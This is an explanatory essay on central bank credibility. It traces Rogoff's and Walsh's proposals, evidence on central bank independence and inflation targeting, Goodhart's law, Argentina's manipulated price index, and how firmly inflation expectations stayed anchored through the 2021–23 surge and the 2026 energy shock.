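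Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. This has a drawback when the economy is subject to shocks. Suppose that in half of all years, events such as oil price rises cut output by 2% at any given level of surprise inflation, and in the other half good luck adds 2%. The bank sees the shock before it acts, but people form their expectations earlier. The last column measures the loss with the public's own weight of 1.

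| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Inflation after a bad shock | Output after a bad shock | Average loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% | −1% | 20 |
| 1/3 | 1% | 1.5% | −1.5% | 12.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −2% | 13 |

A central banker who puts a third as much weight on output as the public does performs much better than one who shares the public's priorities. A central banker who cares only about inflation does slightly worse than the first, because they let each shock fall entirely on output.

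Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a contract could avoid this drawback. If the banker loses an extra 6 units for each point of inflation, average inflation in the example falls to zero, the banker responds to shocks exactly as the public wants, and the average loss is 11. New Zealand's central bank law of 1989 was a rough version of such a contract. The finance minister and the governor agreed on a published inflation target, and the government could dismiss a governor who performed badly against it.

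Each of these appointments is useful only if ministers can't overrule the banker when an election approaches. That is the argument for **central bank independence**, which usually includes long fixed terms for the bank's leaders, control over interest rates and limits on lending to the government.

### Does independence lower inflation?

In the best-known comparison, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked the central banks of sixteen rich countries by independence and compared the countries' inflation between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence. The theory predicts this, since the extra inflation in the third row of the first table does not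 raise output.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, though, and they differ in other ways. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might have had low inflation under any law. Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial lobby against inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade and government debt. In developing countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence did not predict inflation, but that countries that changed governors often tended to have high inflation. Legal independence may have little effect if ministers can replace the governor whenever they like, although high inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal.

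If independence makes promises believable, an independent bank should be able to reduce inflation with a smaller recession. Posen found no sign that it could, which is harder to reconcile with the theory than his other finding.

Single events give somewhat better evidence about belief. When the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, the long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks, before the Bank had time to do much. Thomas Drechsel studied the opposite case, political interference with a central bank. He used records of meetings and calls between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials, and took Richard Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve's chair, Arthur Burns, as his model. He estimated that such pressure raises prices persistently without raising output, and that it affects inflation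 expectations more than an ordinary cut in interest rates does. This is close to the third row, although the estimate depends heavily on one president.

### Do central bankers have to give in?

Alan Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, thought the theory addressed a problem central bankers didn't have. He recalled no colleague who wanted to push output above its sustainable level. In the equations this means k is zero, and so is the excess inflation. Bennett McCallum made a related objection in 1995. Since a central bank can see that giving in every year leads to a loss of 18 and holding firm leads to 9, he argued, it can simply keep inflation low. He also doubted contracts like Walsh's, because the government would have to enforce the penalty, and the government is the one tempted to inflate.

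American history supports them. The Federal Reserve's legal position was the same in 1979, when inflation was above 11%, as in 1983, when it was about 3%. The people in charge had changed, and so had what they were willing to do. In much of Europe, unemployment rose in the 1980s, which should have increased the temptation to inflate, but inflation fell.

Good intentions are not quite enough, however, because the public can't see them. Suppose a new central banker has a k of zero but people still expect 3% inflation. The banker's best choice is 1.5% inflation, with output 1.5% below normal. If people expect last year's rate to continue, inflation halves each year, and output stays below normal until they are convinced. Kydland and Prescott's argument seems to explain why elected governments hand over control of interest rates better than it explains how central bankers behave once they have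 it.

### A target for the goal itself

In 1990 New Zealand became the first country to adopt an **inflation target**, a published inflation rate that the central bank commits to achieving. Canada and Britain followed within three years, and the Federal Reserve announced its 2% target in 2012.

An inflation target appears to avoid Goodhart's law. When velocity changed in the 1980s, a central bank could hit its money target, which was only a proxy, and still miss its goal. A bank that targets inflation aims at its goal directly. It still needs to know how interest rates affect prices, but it hasn't committed to any particular relationship, so if one fails it can use another. Lars Svensson argued in 1997 that the bank's own inflation forecast then serves as its intermediate target. The forecast draws on everything the bank knows, including any information still in money growth. Steering by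 its own forecast also avoids much of the circularity that Bernanke and Woodford found in steering by private forecasts.

A published number also makes reputation work better. People who can't follow a policy rule can still check whether inflation was near 2%.

Inflation targets coincided with low inflation in the 1990s, but Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan questioned how much the targets had contributed. They compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell further in the first group, but those countries had started with higher inflation, and countries with unusually high inflation tended to improve with or without targets. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for this, the targets made little difference. Goodhart's monetary aggregates had the opposite problem, because officials chose them when their records were unusually good and so were likely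 to do worse later.

Goodhart (2006) asked whether his law could explain the euro area's inflation record and the criticism of the European Central Bank's (ECB) strategy. The ECB defined stable prices as inflation below 2%, but it also gave money a prominent role. It calculated that M3 should grow by 4.5% a year, allowing for inflation of about 1.5%, economic growth of 2% to 2.5% and a fall in velocity of 0.5% to 1%. Studies of data from before the euro had found a stable demand for M3. From 2001 M3 nearly always grew faster than 4.5%, often much faster, yet inflation stayed between 2% and 2.5% until 2007.

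The law's wording fits this episode, but its usual mechanism does not explain it. The ECB never forced M3 growth back towards 4.5%, so banks had no control to evade. Investors moved money into safe deposits after share prices fell in 2000. The earlier studies had also combined data from countries with separate currencies and central banks, so a Lucas-style change of regime is another possible explanation. A central bank that keeps inflation steady, as the ECB largely did, also weakens the correlation between inflation and everything else, as the thermostat does. The episode did the ECB little damage because M3 was not its goal. In 2003 it reduced the role of money to a cross-check, which is the flexibility that Svensson's argument relies on.

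### Hitting the number and missing the goal

Strathern's version of the law still applies to a price index, because it is a measurement. The simplest way to meet a target is to falsify the figures. In January 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. Between late 2007 and early 2011 official inflation averaged about 8% a year, while an index that Alberto Cavallo built from supermarket websites averaged about 20%. Over four years, prices would rise by 36% at the official rate and more than double at the rate Cavallo measured.

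Argentina's government fined private economists who published inflation estimates higher than the official figures. In 2013, Argentina became the first country the International Monetary Fund censured over its statistics. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the consumer price index, and published a reformed one in 2016.

Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that Argentine households used the official inflation figures but corrected them for the bias they expected. The false figures still saved the government money, because some of its debt was linked to the index. Argentina had no inflation target at the time, so the episode shows how political pressure can distort an index, not how targeting affects one. Other countries protect their figures by keeping statisticians separate from the central bank and the finance ministry. Anyone can now also check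 official figures easily by collecting prices online, which gives further protection.

Argentina adopted an inflation target once it published honest statistics, but the target failed for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave. In December 2017, with inflation falling too slowly, the government raised its 2018 target from about 10% to 15%. By the autumn of 2018, inflation was above 40% and the central bank had switched to controlling the money supply.

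Price controls hold down the price index without making it inaccurate. When Nixon froze prices and wages in August 1971, statisticians recorded real prices, but the pressure to raise them remained. American inflation jumped to 11% in 1974, partly because firms caught up as the controls ended and partly because of higher oil and food prices. Subsidies have a milder effect of the same kind. In October 2022 the British government capped household energy prices, and taxpayers covered the difference. Measured inflation was accurately lower because households did pay less, but the cap did not reduce the wholesale cost of gas.

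A central bank can also meet its inflation target honestly and still neglect whatever the index omits. American house prices roughly doubled in the decade to 2006, while core inflation remained low. The consumer price index follows rents rather than the price of buying a house, so it gave little warning. Claudio Borio and others at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argued that steady inflation had helped the boom by giving central banks no reason to raise interest rates. Many central bankers reply that interest rates are a poor tool for restraining one market, and that limits on bank lending would do less damage. On either view, the harm came from treating a good inflation record as proof that the economy was sound.

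### Anchored expectations as the next regularity

Inflation targeting has itself come to depend on the regularity that long-run inflation expectations stay near the target when current inflation moves. Central banks rely on this when energy prices jump. Alan Taylor's *Searching for signposts* (2026), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, separates three effects of such a jump: the direct effect on fuel bills, the indirect effect on firms' costs, and "second-round" effects, in which workers ask for higher pay and firms raise prices because they expect others to. A central bank can "look through" the direct and indirect effects, which end by themselves, but not the second-round effects.

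Kim and Ulate state in *Are Inflation Expectations Currently Well Anchored?* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2026) that tolerating an inflation shock to protect output is viable only if expectations are well anchored. That anchoring looks like the kind of relationship Goodhart warned about. It held in the past under central banks that kept inflation close to target, and a bank that relies on it will let inflation move further from target.

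Suppose people start out expecting 2% inflation, and each year they move their long-run expectation a tenth of the way toward actual inflation. A shock adds 4 points to inflation for one year, and the central bank does not tighten policy in response. Expectations rise to 2.4%, which seems too small an increase to justify a recession. Inflation then matches expectations for the next few years, so they stay at 2.4%. After three such shocks, they reach 3.2%. Each decision not to respond was reasonable on its own, but together they raised expectations by more than half of the original target.

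The seriousness of this danger depends on why people expect 2% inflation. They may trust the announced target, or they may have lived through decades in which bursts of inflation faded quickly and would have formed the same expectation without any announcement. Expectations became steadier after central banks adopted targets, which fits both explanations. Japan's experience favours the second. The Bank of Japan has had a 2% target since 2013, but for years the public went on expecting the near-zero inflation it was used to. According to *Japan's Missing Inflation Anchor* (2026), that near-zero anchor has now largely disappeared and expectations have not settled at 2% either, which leaves prices and the yen more exposed to shocks.

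If experience determines how firmly inflation expectations are anchored, past policy can strengthen or weaken them for a long time. *From Volcker to the Pandemic Era* (Jørgensen and Lansing, 2026) finds in simulations that a slower disinflation in the 1980s would have reduced output less but left expectations more weakly anchored for decades. Expectations can also start to lose their anchor before anyone reacts. *Losing the Inflation Anchor* (Reis, 2021) combines market prices, professional forecasts and the spread of households' survey answers, and concludes that this had begun in the United States as early as 1967.

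Officials can't learn how firmly inflation expectations are anchored just by watching calm years. Vansteenberghe, following the economist John Cochrane, explains that in the standard model the central bank keeps inflation steady through its response to events that never happen if people believe in that response. The years after 2020 came closer to a test of those expectations.

### The surge and the Federal Reserve's average

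In August 2020 the Federal Reserve changed its strategy. Inflation had mostly been below 2% since 2012, so the Fed promised to seek an average of 2% over time by aiming for moderately higher inflation for a while after a period below 2%. It also said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, whereas it had previously referred to deviations in either direction.

The aim was to make policy stronger when nominal interest rates could fall no further. Higher expected inflation would still lower the real interest rate and so encourage borrowing. This reverses Kydland and Prescott's problem, because the bank promises inflation that it will no longer want once the economy has recovered. People may therefore doubt that the inflation will come.

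Inflation rose for other reasons. Supply chains broke down, governments spent heavily, and energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain that October. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when consumer prices were already 8.5% higher than a year before.

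Bocola, Dovis and colleagues (2024), in *Bond Market Views of the Fed*, examined whether investors had noticed a change of policy. They compared daily movements in the inflation implied by bond prices and in expected interest rates. If investors think the central bank fights inflation, news that raises expected inflation should also raise expected interest rates. The link had been positive and stable for over twenty years but weakened substantially between 2020 and 2022. Presenting the work in 2025, Bocola and colleagues gave the new strategy and the zero interest rate throughout 2021 as possible reasons.

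Cieślak (2025) reports in *Discussion of Bond Market Views of the Fed* that investors' estimate of how strongly policy responds to inflation fell by 30% to 50%. In the model, inflation would have peaked at 5% instead of 9% if policy had followed the old rule.

The second figure is less certain than the first. Inflation peaked higher in Britain and the euro area, which had made no similar promise to let inflation overshoot for a while to raise its average, although gas prices also hurt them more. The weaker link may also have another explanation. *When Is Monetary Policy Transmission Strongest?* (Najjar and Shapiro, 2026) cites evidence that the Federal Reserve responds less to inflation caused by supply problems than to inflation caused by demand. Investors who saw supply problems in 2021 would therefore have expected a smaller response under the old strategy too.

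The Federal Reserve abandoned its average inflation target in August 2025. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said there had been "nothing intentional or moderate about the inflation that arrived". The Fed's new statement returned to a plain 2% target, removed the language about shortfalls in employment and promised a "balanced approach" when its goals for prices and jobs conflict.

### Did the anchor hold?

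Armantier, Koşar and colleagues (2026), in *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge*, used the New York Fed's monthly survey of American households. Between 2014 and 2021 the typical household expected inflation of about 2.8% at every horizon. By June 2022 the median expectation for one year ahead had risen by more than 4 percentage points. The median for three years ahead rose by at most 1.7 points, and the median for five years ahead stayed mostly stable. People blamed temporary shortages of labour and goods, and many began to expect prices to fall later. The stable five-year median is therefore only partly reassuring, because it can stay near 3% while more people expect deflation and others expect high inflation.

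Firms' expectations were less stable. The San Francisco Fed's *Firms’ Inflation Expectations During the Pandemic-Era Surge* (2026) reports that firms' longer-term inflation expectations drifted up for a time, as did their estimates of the Federal Reserve's inflation target. Firms seem to have inferred the target from actual inflation. Their expectations and their estimates of the target largely returned to normal once inflation fell.

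Investors' long-run inflation expectations remained the most stable. Bundick, Smith and Van der Meer (2024), in *Maintaining the Anchor*, examined how long-term interest rates in nine advanced economies reacted to unexpected inflation figures, and concluded that inflation targeting had kept expectations anchored. This is compatible with Bocola and colleagues' findings, because an investor can expect a central bank to tolerate above-target inflation for two years and still expect 2% inflation in ten years.

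American inflation then fell from 9.1% to 3.0% in a year while unemployment stayed at about 3.6%. In the Volcker disinflation, unemployment had reached 10.8%. An ECB blog post of March 2026 argues that stable expectations made the euro area's disinflation quicker and reduced the economic harm, and the Banque de France credits them with limiting the rise in interest rates. Both are probably partly right. But inflation would also have fallen with little harm if most of it had come from shortages that ended. The two explanations are hard to separate because people's long-run expectations also stay stable when they believe a shock is temporary.

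### Measures of the anchor in 2026

The United States faced a second energy shock before inflation had returned to target. Consumer price inflation was 2.7% in December 2025 (CBS News' *CPI rose at 2.7% annual rate in December as inflation remains sticky* (2026)). After war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, petrol rose from $3.06 a gallon in February 2026 to $4.65 in May. By October, inflation was 3.8% on the measure the Federal Reserve targets, and core inflation was 3.3%, its highest in three years (ABC News' *Inflation remains uncomfortably high despite a retreat in gas prices* (2026)). American inflation has been above 2% for more than five years.

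Kim and Ulate measure the strength of the anchor by how far investors' long-run inflation expectations move when the Federal Reserve surprises them. Suppose the Fed raises its rate by a quarter of a point more than investors expected. If they already trust the 2% target, they have no reason to change their inflation forecast for ten years ahead. If they doubt it, they take the surprise as a sign of resolve and lower their forecast. The more the forecast falls, the weaker the anchor. Kim and Ulate find that the American anchor varied in strength between 1999 and 2026 and has been getting stronger since 2022.

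A weakness of the measure is that, according to Najjar and Shapiro, policy surprises affect long-horizon interest rates mainly when demand is driving inflation. Much of the inflation since 2022 has come from supply, so the response may have shrunk for a reason unrelated to trust. Earlier in the year, the San Francisco Fed's *Fed Communications and Inflation Expectations* (2026) reported that surprises do move investors' inflation expectations, most strongly at longer horizons. Both findings can be true if the response is shrinking but is not yet close to zero.

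For the euro area, *Capturing inflation expectations (de‑)anchoring and what survey-based metrics are telling us* (Bates, Meyler and colleagues, 2026) applies several tests to the ECB's surveys of consumers, firms and professional forecasters.

| Test | What would count as anchored | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Consumers and firms expect 1–3% in three years; forecasters expect 1.8–2.2% in five years | Fewer firms in the range than before the war, little change for the others, all above 2022–23 |
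| Reaction to shocks | Long-run forecasts move little when the same person revises the one-year forecast | Forecasters' hardly move; consumers' do, but slightly less than before |
| Disagreement | The middle half of answers lie close together | Broadly stable, and lower than in 2022–23 |
| High expectations | Few consumers or firms expect more than 5%; few forecasters expect more than 2.5% | Higher for consumers and firms after the war began, but below 2022–23; one forecaster |

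Bates and colleagues conclude that inflation expectations are broadly anchored but need watching. However, the range that counts as consistent with the target is wide for firms. It includes their median expectation for three years ahead, which was 3.0% in early 2026, a full point above the target. Bates and colleagues point out that consumers and firms everywhere tend to give answers that are too high, so the lack of change matters more than the level. In the same survey, firms' expectation for one year ahead rose from 2.6% to 3.0%, while their three-year expectation did not change.

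American consumers are the main reason for doubt. The Cleveland Fed's *How Anchored Are Short-Run Inflation Expectations Today?* (2026) finds that professional forecasters' one-year expectations are still well anchored, but that the anchoring of consumers' expectations worsened in 2025, before the war, to a degree it compares with the late 1970s. One-year expectations ought to react to current inflation, but three-year expectations have risen too. Wolf Street's *Consumer “Inflation Expectations” Throw the Fed another Curveball* (2026), a blog post on survey data, puts them at 3.34% in June 2026, the highest in four years, after a steady 3.0% in 2025.

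Petrol prices could push inflation expectations up in steps. Kim and Sung (2026), in *Consumer Vibe Check*, followed the same households from month to month and found that people raise their inflation forecasts when they expect petrol to get more expensive, but hardly lower them when they expect it to get cheaper. The effect is moderate on average, but petrol prices that rise and then fall back can still leave expectations higher than before, much as in the example of the three shocks.

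Investors' and forecasters' inflation expectations thus look well anchored, and households' less so. The expectations of households and firms probably matter more for wages and shop prices. Reis's work on the 1960s also suggests paying attention to how much households' answers vary, because the median can look steady while expectations are already becoming less anchored.

### Pressure on central banks

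The Federal Reserve has faced the new inflation under unusual political pressure from President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, his choice as chair, said in July 2026 that the Fed would remain independent and bring inflation down (ABC News, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026). The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September and left it there in October. *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Bank of America analysts who thought the Fed was "falling behind the curve". Economists expect another rate rise at the Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December.

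So far, the Federal Reserve has done the opposite of what the president asked, but the legal protection behind that choice is in dispute. Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026) reports that in October Trump began a new effort to remove Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. If a president could dismiss governors over policy, the Fed's independence would resemble that of central banks in the developing countries Cukierman studied, where the law mattered less than how often governors lost their jobs. Investors could react before interest rates changed. In the first table, people who expect a future board to cheat already write 3% into their contracts, and a board that then holds firm faces the outcome in the last row.

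In Barro and Gordon's model, the government inflates because it gains more from extra output than it loses from higher prices. American voters may have increased that loss. Rising prices drove large Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to PBS News' *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026), although the economy was growing quickly and few people were losing their jobs. A president who expects to lose votes over inflation has less reason to force a central bank to create it, provided that the inflation would arrive before the election.
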